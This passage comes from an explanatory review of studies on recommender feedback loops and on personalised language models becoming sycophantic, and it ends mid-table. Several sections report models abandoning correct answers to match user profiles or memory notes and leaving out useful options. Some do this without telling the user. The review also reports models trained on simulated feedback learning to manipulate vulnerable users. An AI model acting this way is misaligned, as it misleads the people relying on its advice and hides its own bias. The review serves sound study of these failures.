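A recommender may even increase engagement by changing what its users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who were easier to engage if they had certain tastes. They compared a system trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-run engagement, and scored the items users chose against both the users' current tastes and their original ones.

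| What the system was trained to maximise | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The system trained on long-run engagement got the highest engagement by moving users towards items that had no value to them by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which gives a company a reason not to use it. Original tastes are an imperfect standard, since people can be glad to have acquired new ones. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement, and they note that nobody had measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice.

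Newer simulations start from real purchases and listening histories. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Its simulated users follow a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves. At the end of the simulation, users who followed more recommendations could appear to consume more varied items. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found the same pattern, with individual shoppers' purchases 11–35% less concentrated. But variety across all shoppers taken together usually fell, by up to 28%, because more people were buying the same things.

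But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed simulated users over time, the variety of each user's choices declined under every recommender. Recommendations can therefore seem to broaden choices when measured at a single point in time, even while everyone's choices are narrowing. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their choices were, not whether that variety rose or fell in the long run. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of the options they consider are items they have often chosen before.

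### What happens on real platforms

Personalisation can be very fast. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers searched for a topic on TikTok, watched 25 videos about it and recorded the next 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The feed quickly adapted to each of the three topics they tried. Few people stick to one topic as strictly as the researchers did, though, and an audit of this kind can't show what a real user would have watched without the recommendations.

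In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem with bots that copied real people's viewing. They selected 125 viewing histories from a US panel of 87,988 people, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked videos from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top one in the sidebar.

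On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not, on their own, pulling people towards the extremes. It doesn't rule out a loop in which viewers' choices also contribute, because a partisan viewer can pick the most partisan video from a fairly moderate list. The real people's viewing histories may also reflect earlier recommendations. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content.

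*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions, using 8,883 Americans and a site that resembled YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos. Some got balanced lists, with two videos from each side, and others got slanted lists, with three from the same side as the video they had just watched.

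The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. They raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. The experiments could reliably detect average opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons showed none. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that became more extreme changed opinions no more than those that didn't. None of the recommendations drew on participants' viewing histories, so the experiments tested slanted lists and not personalisation itself.

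*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which covered 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the existing recommendation algorithm, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated on the same titles and viewing 1.2% less concentrated. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles. Most of the gains went to moderately popular titles, with little change for obscure ones.

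All of this study's authors worked at Netflix. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment compares better personalisation with slightly worse personalisation, not with none. Watching more titles also doesn't necessarily mean watching more kinds of title, since a subscriber could watch eleven crime dramas instead of ten. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that if Netflix recommended titles at random, engagement would fall by 16% and the overall diversity of viewing would barely improve.

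Deliberately adding variety may reduce clicks. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial in which the click rate was 65.4% for standard personalised recommendations and 62.1% for a version designed to be more diverse. A system that learns only from clicks would favour the standard version, even if some users would benefit from the more diverse one.

Opinions did change in a longer experiment on X. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, and neither switch affected partisanship or hostility towards the other party. The algorithm favoured conservative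 content and political activists over traditional news outlets, so the shift may reflect a general slant in what it showed people rather than a loop that took each user further in their own direction.

The type of content may matter more than its political balance. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain on another experiment with X feeds, a researcher argues that changing users' exposure to different ideologies often does little, while changing their exposure to animosity has a measurable effect. The experiment ran at the height of the 2024 US election campaign and measured only short-term effects.

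### Why measured effects are smaller than simulated ones

People find many things without a recommender. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Counting all such clicks attributes roughly 10–30% of a site's activity to recommenders, which probably overstates their effect. The Netflix figures suggest something similar, since about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations but making them random would reduce engagement by only 16%.

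Some simulations also assume the reinforcement that causes the runaway feedback loop. Real users get bored, and platforms keep adding new items. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, both of these slow or stop the loop.

But short experiments can miss slow changes. In Grace's case, the share of cooking videos rises by only 5 percentage points after one week but by 38 after ten. Participants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues watched for an average of 23 minutes. If a session moved opinions by 0.005, the experiments would almost certainly have missed it, yet 20 sessions would move them by 0.1 if the effect didn't fade. A large effect on a few people is just as hard to detect, because a shift of 0.5 in 1% of participants also changes the average by only 0.005.

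Experiments that switch personalisation off may also miss effects that last after it stops. A few weeks without personalisation might show no change in people who have used it for years, even if those years had a large effect on them. The X experiment is consistent with this, since turning the algorithm on moved opinions and turning it off did not move them back.

### From recommending items to advising on decisions

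A recommender selects items and is rarely presented as judging a plan. If Grace's app stops offering travel videos, she still knows that they exist and can search for them. If Ben's decision aid stops mentioning that his launch has a 20% chance of failure, he has no reason to look for the figure, because he believes he already has it. The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study know nearly everything about an item's value before they choose it, whereas advice is useful mainly for what the user doesn't know. An omission could therefore harm Ben far more than it harms those simulated users.

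Variety is also the wrong goal for an adviser. Ada's adviser should recommend a launch whenever it would be good for her, even if that is every time. Ben's aid could give him ten varied points about a launch and leave out the only one that would change his mind. The Netflix results should therefore give Ben little reassurance, and Ada would have no reason to worry if her advice became less varied.

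The weak effects on political opinions may not carry over to decision-support AI either. Most Americans have already heard arguments on both sides of gun control, so a few more videos add little. A manager who asks about a new product may have heard no arguments against it, so what the system presents could have more influence.

Decision-support aids do share the problem with training data. An aid that learns from accepted advice gets no data on the objections it left out, just as SmartCDS could not record how doctors would have responded to hidden alerts. With the random exploration that Jiang and colleagues recommend, the aid would sometimes raise a sound objection that it predicts the user will dismiss. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues is also relevant if a developer trains an aid to keep people coming back, because the aid could do better at this by making its user easier to please.

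How long an aid keeps old information matters too. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch far-right videos and then switch to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from YouTube's sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, even for bots with a long far-right history. A few far-right recommendations remained on the homepage after 90 moderate videos, and the homepage changed more slowly for bots with longer far-right histories. If Ben became more careful, an aid that relied on his recent decisions could adjust quickly, while one with years of notes might go on treating him as bold.

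People make large decisions much less often than they click, which should slow the loop. Grace gives the app about 50 views a week, but if Ben launches four products a year and his aid retrains after each one, ten rounds take two and a half years. An aid that pooled data from many managers would go through those rounds much sooner. However, its advice to different managers could become more alike, as the users' choices did in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, and Ben might then get advice that suits Ada.

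## Tests of language models: whether knowing the user makes a model agree more

Researchers can directly test the claim that adapting to a user makes AI disagree less by asking a chatbot the same question with and without information about the user. In most tests, models agreed more when given this information. The effect ranged from almost nothing to the loss of more than half of a model's correct answers. In one study, however, personalised advice was more critical.

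### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to give answers that people like. Usually, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. If raters tend to pick answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree with its users.

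In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants were sycophantic and often abandoned correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" They linked this to raters' preference for answers that matched their own views, an explanation their paper made well known. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

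Raters' preference for agreement may be weaker than this history suggests. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In two of them, raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time. In the third, which sampled people from five countries, the figure was 52%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. On false claims about morals or relationships, raters in one collection clearly favoured the more agreeable answers, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable ones.

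A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect, because training pushes a model toward the answers that score highest. If agreeing always earns a slightly higher score, the highest-scoring policy is to agree every time, just as Grace's app could get the most views by offering only cooking videos.

Developers also use AI models to rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and had a model write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of criteria and on its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the values agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of test cases,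 compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The effect was modest even though the values were selected to produce it, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

Once training has rewarded a model for agreeing with users, a user profile helps it agree, just as the rumour about Ben's estimate helped his analyst agree with him.

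### Real conversation histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories in its test. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each.

The researchers first measured agreement sycophancy, meaning overly agreeable or flattering answers. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the writer did. Five models answered each story with no context, with a student's conversations as context, or with a short profile that software had distilled from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

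| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with a profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations, although it contained no information that wasn't in the conversations. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. If so, developers could reduce the effect by changing a few lines of text.

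Some of the increase does not depend on knowing the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. A test that compares a long history with no history therefore tends to overstate the effect of personalisation.

Perspective sycophancy means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely. To measure it, two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students rated how well each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Access made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer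 to their own views than when it could infer nothing. This form of sycophancy seems to depend on what the model has learned about the user, so it could grow as conversation histories get longer.

### Profiles that fit the user

An aid should agree with a user who is right, so a good test has to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to get a model to agree with a claim made by a particular invented user. They labelled each claim as false, contested or impossible to verify, and counted agreement against the model only if the claim needed a correction or a caveat.

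Across 14 models, placing the user's profile just before the message raised undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points. Agreement rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement. This is fairly strong evidence that the increase depends on the profile matching the user, not just on the extra text. When about 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) of conversation separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no context.

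The users' manner had more effect than their profiles. Without any profile, models gave undeserved agreement to 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but to only 14% from users who seemed open to it. A check's objections should not depend on how keen Ben sounds, so many of these models were already poor checks before they knew anything about him.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, report much larger effects. In their test, PRISK, they gave 13 models a profile, memories of earlier conversations, both or neither. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 on relevance, coverage and neutrality, with higher scores being better. The relevance score falls when an answer includes personal details irrelevant to the question. The coverage score is the share of options useful to this user that the answer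 mentions. The neutrality score falls as an answer moves from a general answer towards the user's preferences.

| Average of 13 models | Relevance | Coverage | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 100 | 81 | 87 |
| Memories | 95 | 55 | 67 |
| Profile | 51 | 43 | 31 |
| Profile and memories | 54 | 40 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. Each figure is the number of points lost between the first row and the last, so the third does not mean that 61.7% of answers became sycophantic.

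The neutrality score also can't fully separate sycophancy from good service. An aid that recommended the launch to Ada because she accepts the risk would lose points for drifting from a general answer. Wang and colleagues chose questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, which makes drift more suspicious. When they reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched to the opposite side. But they also say that whether a change is harmful depends on the task. A switch that is reasonable in advice about where to go on holiday would be alarming in advice about whether a drug is safe.

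The fall in coverage is harder to excuse, because the score counts only options that would be useful to this user. With a profile and memories, the models left out 60% of these options, up from 19%. The user cannot see which ones are missing, although a personalised answer may discuss the remaining options in more depth. The omissions also varied with the user's age, gender and health.

### Profiles and memories that point to a wrong answer

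Two 2026 studies come from Writer, an enterprise AI vendor (Claburn, 2026, *Memory and personalization make AI more likely to tell you what you want to hear*). Writer therefore has a commercial interest in how businesses judge the reliability of AI models.

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about companies' financial filings. In some trials, the user openly proposed a wrong answer. In others, the researchers gave the model information about the user's beliefs, preferences or past behaviour, written to contradict the right answer.

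Models usually lost more accuracy when information about the user implied a preference for a wrong answer than when the user openly proposed one. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 scored 87% with no information about the user and 87% when the user proposed a wrong answer, but only 49% when the information about the user pointed to one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, 71% and 24% in the same three conditions. Adding harmless text barely changed the scores. On harder tasks that required the models to find documents themselves, GPT-5.2's score fell from 67% to 52%, while Claude Opus 4.5's did not fall.

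The models rarely warned the user about this influence. When GPT-5.2 got an answer wrong on the first set, it did not acknowledge the effect of the user's preferences 76% of the time. This rose to 90% when the information came through a software tool, as it would from a memory system. A manager reading such an answer would see a figure from a company's accounts and have no reason to suspect that their own opinion had influenced it.

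These results show how badly a profile can mislead a model, but not how often this happens in practice, because few real profiles contradict the right answer to the question the user is asking. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also be what the user wanted, for example if an analyst prefers a different way of calculating a ratio.

The second study, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), tested five models with three commercial memory systems, which save short notes from past conversations and add them to later questions. In each simulated conversation, a user expressed a misconception. The researchers took the questions that a model had answered correctly with no history and counted how many it now got wrong in the direction of the user's mistake.

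On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this switch 1.6% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation and 40.2% of the time with notes from a system called Mem0. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2%. The questions came from scenarios where people strongly agree about what is right, so reasonable differences in values alone don't explain the switches.

The notes did more harm than the full conversation because they tended to include the user's claim and omit the assistant's reply. If Ben's aid once told him that the risk was 20% and he dismissed this, the only note might be that Ben puts it at 5%. Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 notes per moral question. In a further test, the switching rate with Mem0 was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With a system called Zep, the rate was lower after criticism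 (15.7%) than after support (24.8%).

Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user's stored belief was right, models that had been wrong on a moral question switched to the right answer 72–87% of the time. But a good model has few mistakes to correct. GPT-5.2 answered about 95 of every 100 moral questions correctly without help. At the rates above, it would lose about 39 of those right answers if the user were always wrong, and gain at most 4 or 5 if the user were always right. Memory would therefore improve its answers overall only if the user was right roughly nine times as often as wrong.

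The effect was much smaller for science and medicine. The science test combined 200 medical questions with 198 difficult questions from other sciences. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistake 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and 2.6–3.7% of the time with the memory systems. This is reassuring for facts that a model knows well, but a doctor is more likely to ask for help when the answer is unclear. Even a small rate could matter if a hospital asks enough questions. At the highest rate, a memory system would add about 26 such errors, compared with the full conversation, per 1,000 questions where the user is mistaken and the model would otherwise have been right.

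### Personalised advice that challenges the user

Kelley and Riedl (2026) got a different result in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They distinguish a model's warmth from its epistemic independence, which means keeping to a judgement of fact or merit whatever the user believes or prefers. Nine models answered questions from five datasets with and without a profile of an invented user. For the open-ended questions, an AI judge picked which of the two answers had more of a given quality. If the profile had no effect, the judge would pick the personalised answer 50% of the time.

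| Setting | Quality | Personalised answer had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional support | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Tentative wording | 70.0% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Moral judgement | Responsibility placed on the user | 50.3% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's view | 70.4% |

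In personal advice, the personalised answers were warmer but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. If the model had information that Ben was impulsive, its answer might include a question about why he was in such a hurry to launch. Kelley and Riedl think the model's role explains the pattern, because an adviser can use information about someone to diagnose a problem, while a debating partner uses it to find common ground.

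The debate result is weaker evidence of deference than it sounds, because an answer can meet the judge's definition of openness and still disagree with the user. The judge's instructions defined openness by words such as "might" and "could", questions, and invitations to discuss.

User profiles made little difference on questions with a known answer. When a user said they strongly believed a wrong answer to a law or philosophy question, accuracy fell by 14 or 15 percentage points without a profile and by 15 or 16 with one.

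### Ten rounds of pressure

Kelley and Riedl also tested whether advice gets worse over a longer conversation. They wrote 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. For example, the user wants to keep to a budget but also wants a reason to buy something. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B gave advice, and another played the user, asking for an easier way and rejecting anything that took effort. After each of ten rounds, an AI judge decided whether the advice still served the long-term goal.

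The advice gradually shifted toward the user's preference. In Kelley and Riedl's statistical model, each round multiplied the odds that the adviser would side with that preference by about 1.4. At that rate, an adviser with a 5% chance of siding with it in the first round would have a 55% chance by the tenth. A test that stops after one answer would miss most of this shift.

Giving the adviser a profile of the user did not significantly speed up the change. But advisers gave way significantly more often when the user's arguments drew heavily on personal experience, feelings and relationships. The same was true in ten-round debates.

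The setup made it easy for the adviser to give in. Its instructions listed reasons why agreement was tempting, such as the user's satisfaction, and the simulated user never accepted a good argument. Kelley and Riedl group this test with the debates, as a conversation between peers. But it is also the test that most resembles a manager arguing with a decision aid, which casts some doubt on the idea that the adviser role protects a model's independence.

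### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly on the Reddit stories. Jain and colleagues found that profiles made some models far less likely to tell users they were at fault, while Kelley and Riedl found no change in how much responsibility the models placed on users. The two studies used different models but also differed in at least three other ways.

The studies built their user profiles in different ways. Jain and colleagues drew theirs from each student's own conversations and told the model to personalise its answer. Kelley and Riedl combined traits such as age, income and extraversion at random, paired each profile with a random question and didn't tell the model how to use the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the wrong user hardly affected agreement, so it isn't surprising that random profiles had little effect on moral judgements. In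 Writer's financial study, by contrast, the information about the user was written to favour a particular wrong answer.

The questions also differed. Kelley and Riedl reduced each request for advice to a neutral core question, which removed most of the user's story. A question such as how to avoid regretting a purchase gives the model little to agree with. A profile gives the model something to discuss, such as the user's anxiety, and a judge may count that discussion as a challenge to the question's framing.

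Finally, the judges measured different things. A forced choice between two answers shows which one is more accepting, but not by how much. For example, if every personalised answer had one extra sentence that mildly questioned the user's framing, a perfect judge would choose the personalised answer as more accepting in 0% of pairs. Jain and colleagues instead asked whether an answer suggested any fault, which can miss a change from strong criticism to a faint hint. AI judges also make mistakes. Jain and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge did so about 92% of the time.

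The Meta study is probably the best guide to the typical effect, because it separates deserved from undeserved agreement and controls for the length of the text and the fit of the profile. However, it relies on invented users. An increase of 7 points would be easy to miss in a single conversation but would affect many decisions across a company.

Newer models don't consistently do better. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in the tests by Jain and colleagues, but the later GPT-5.4's neutrality score fell from 76 to 21 in PRISK. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed in the Meta study, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often adopted users' moral mistakes from memory notes. A buyer therefore can't rely on one good score. None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026, so the figures may be out of date.

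### Matching a decision-maker on purpose

Some developers want a model to decide as a particular person would. In the Moment, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA, began from the observation that two experienced leaders may make different decisions in the same situation when there is no single right answer. DARPA (2022) gives battlefield medicine as an example. The programme started with triage (deciding whom to treat first). According to Turek (2024), it aims to build algorithms that share key attributes of trusted humans, and to score how closely the two match. A contractor's statement republished by Seawaves includes risk tolerance among the attributes to tune.

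In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this on 62 medical triage scenarios. Each scenario offered choices that reflected a high or low level of an attribute, such as fairness, willingness to follow protocol or risk aversion. A risk-averse medic, for example, may accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid the worst cases. The researchers described the target attribute to the model in plain words and checked whether it picked the matching choice.

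They also tried a voting method in which the model answered five times under an instruction to be, for example, highly risk-averse, and five times under the opposite instruction. Each choice in the first set counted as a vote for the chosen option, and each choice in the second set as a vote against it.

With no instruction, Llama 2 13B matched the target about half the time. With a description of the attribute, it matched 80% of the time for high levels and 76% for low ones, and voting raised these figures to 83% and 86%. Risk aversion was one of the two hardest attributes to match, and only eight scenarios tested it. Falcon 7B hardly improved. Both models are small and date from 2023, and current ones may well follow such instructions better.

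This kind of matching suits Ada, but the scenarios tested only values, so they can't show whether a model that adopts someone's risk appetite also adopts their mistaken beliefs. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses a design that could help distinguish adopting a person's values from adopting their beliefs. It asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. In some versions, it also tells the model how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone needlessly.

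If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer anyone whose chance of needing emergency care is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. A patient with a 15% chance should therefore get a referral in the first case but not in the second, and the model's estimate should be 15% in both. An aid for Ada and Ben should likewise give them the same probability, even when its recommendations to them differ.

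DARPA's programme measures success partly by trust, which Turek defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that matching increased this willingness in the first phase. Kitware is a contractor on the programme, and several of its staff worked on the study by Hu and colleagues. The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity and to decisions without a human in the loop.

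People's willingness to delegate to an algorithm is a poor measure of how well it checks their judgment. A medic who routinely underestimates internal bleeding may be reassured by an algorithm that does the same, although the shared error makes it less useful as a second opinion.

### A model's own appetite for risk

A language model has risk preferences even when it knows nothing about its user. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that these preferences varied widely between models but were stable within each one. Training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest made it more cautious. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% reduction in its risk appetite.

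An earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), describes the method. In one task, a model decides how much of $10 to put into an investment that is equally likely to double or disappear. The expected gain is zero, so even a mildly cautious investor would put in nothing, and a model that invests a lot shows risk-seeking behavior.

The researchers also retrained one small model, Mistral 7B, to be harmless, helpful and honest. The original model's answers usually described it as neutral about risk. After retraining, 98% of its answers described it as risk-averse, and it moved money from shares into government bonds. Its average score for predicting companies' future investment from their earnings calls fell from 0.124 to 0.001, which made it nearly useless for forecasting. Training for only one of the three qualities improved the forecasts, so the problem came from training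 for all three together.

This kind of caution could mislead Ada. Suppose her aid has the right figure of 20% but weighs a dollar lost twice as heavily as a dollar gained. It would value the launch at 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 2 × 3 = −0.4 and advise against it, although the launch is good by her own standards. Without personalisation, she would still get this advice. Telling the aid about her risk appetite should fix it, but Ouyang and colleagues found that retrained models stayed cautious even when told to seek risk.

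## Experiments with people: whether agreeable or personalised advice changes decisions

An agreeable answer does harm only if it changes what someone believes or does. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether this happens. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with an approving chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they were right than people whose chatbot disapproved. In the other, an ordinary chatbot mostly supported the choice people were already inclined to make, but on average it moved them away from that choice.

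### Confidence from advice that agrees

Psychologists studied agreeable advice before people could get it from chatbots. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in various foods, showed them other people's estimates and let them revise their own. The researchers sometimes drew the other estimates at random and sometimes picked ones close to the participant's own. The hand-picked estimates left people more confident but less accurate than the random ones did.

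Suppose Ben thinks a snack has 200 calories, when it really has 300. Six other people guess 180, 220, 280, 320, 380 and 420. If Ben averages all six guesses with his own, he gets about 286. If he sees only the two guesses closest to his, 180 and 220, his average is still 200, but he feels surer because two people nearly agree with him.

People make this mistake because they overlook how the opinions came to agree. If a chatbot has just read Ben's opinion, its answer may be more like the two hand-picked guesses than the full set of six.

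### Quarrels with other people

Chatbots take the user's side in personal matters far more often than people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, people approved of what the writer had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models 87%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues took their stories from. The forum had blamed the writer in every dispute, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Given statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models approved 47% of the time.

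According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is easy to misread, because the 49 appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, not a relative increase. The average treats people's approval of the harmful acts as zero. On general advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models more than twice as often, whereas a 49% increase would have raised the rate to only 58%.

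For general advice and harmful acts, the rates also leave out any answer that didn't clearly approve or disapprove. On general advice, the typical model gave a clear answer to only 885 of 3,027 questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes from the forum. In all four, the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's behaviour. In the other experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologising.

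| Effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect also appeared in the messages that participants in the imagined disputes drafted to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

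Whether the approval was warm and chatty or neutral made no detectable difference to these judgments. Participants trusted a reply more when told it came from a person rather than AI, but it influenced them about equally in both cases. The effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective. This is a concern for decision aids, because people may scrutinise a tool that presents itself as neutral analysis less than they would a flattering friend.

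The experiments do not show what would have happened without a chatbot. In the live chats in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other had instructions to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 1.04-point difference could therefore mean that approval made people surer, that condemnation made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

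Neither of these chatbots served as a check, because one approved of whatever the user had done and the other condemned it. The live chats also had no standard for who was at fault, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. The imagined disputes are better evidence that participants were mistaken, because forum members had read the same story and blamed the writer.

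### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who had no chatbot. Each of the 1,510 participants, all US adults, made ten decisions from a set of 30. The set came from earlier research, so the economists could not pick tasks that suited their argument. It included dividing savings between a bank account and shares, sharing $3 with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and working out a tax bill. Most of the decisions could affect what participants earned.

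For each decision, participants read the task and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. A prewritten opening message described the task and the participant's leaning to the chatbot, and only 14% of participants edited it. The ordinary chatbot had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

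To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up and had an AI model identify which ones each chatbot raised. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points.

The main result concerns the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions, which grows if a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they were leaning. In the task of sharing $3, for example, the gap is the average amount given by people who leaned towards generosity minus the average given by people who leaned against it. Conlon and Schwardmann measured every gap in standard deviations so that they could combine the tasks.

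| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
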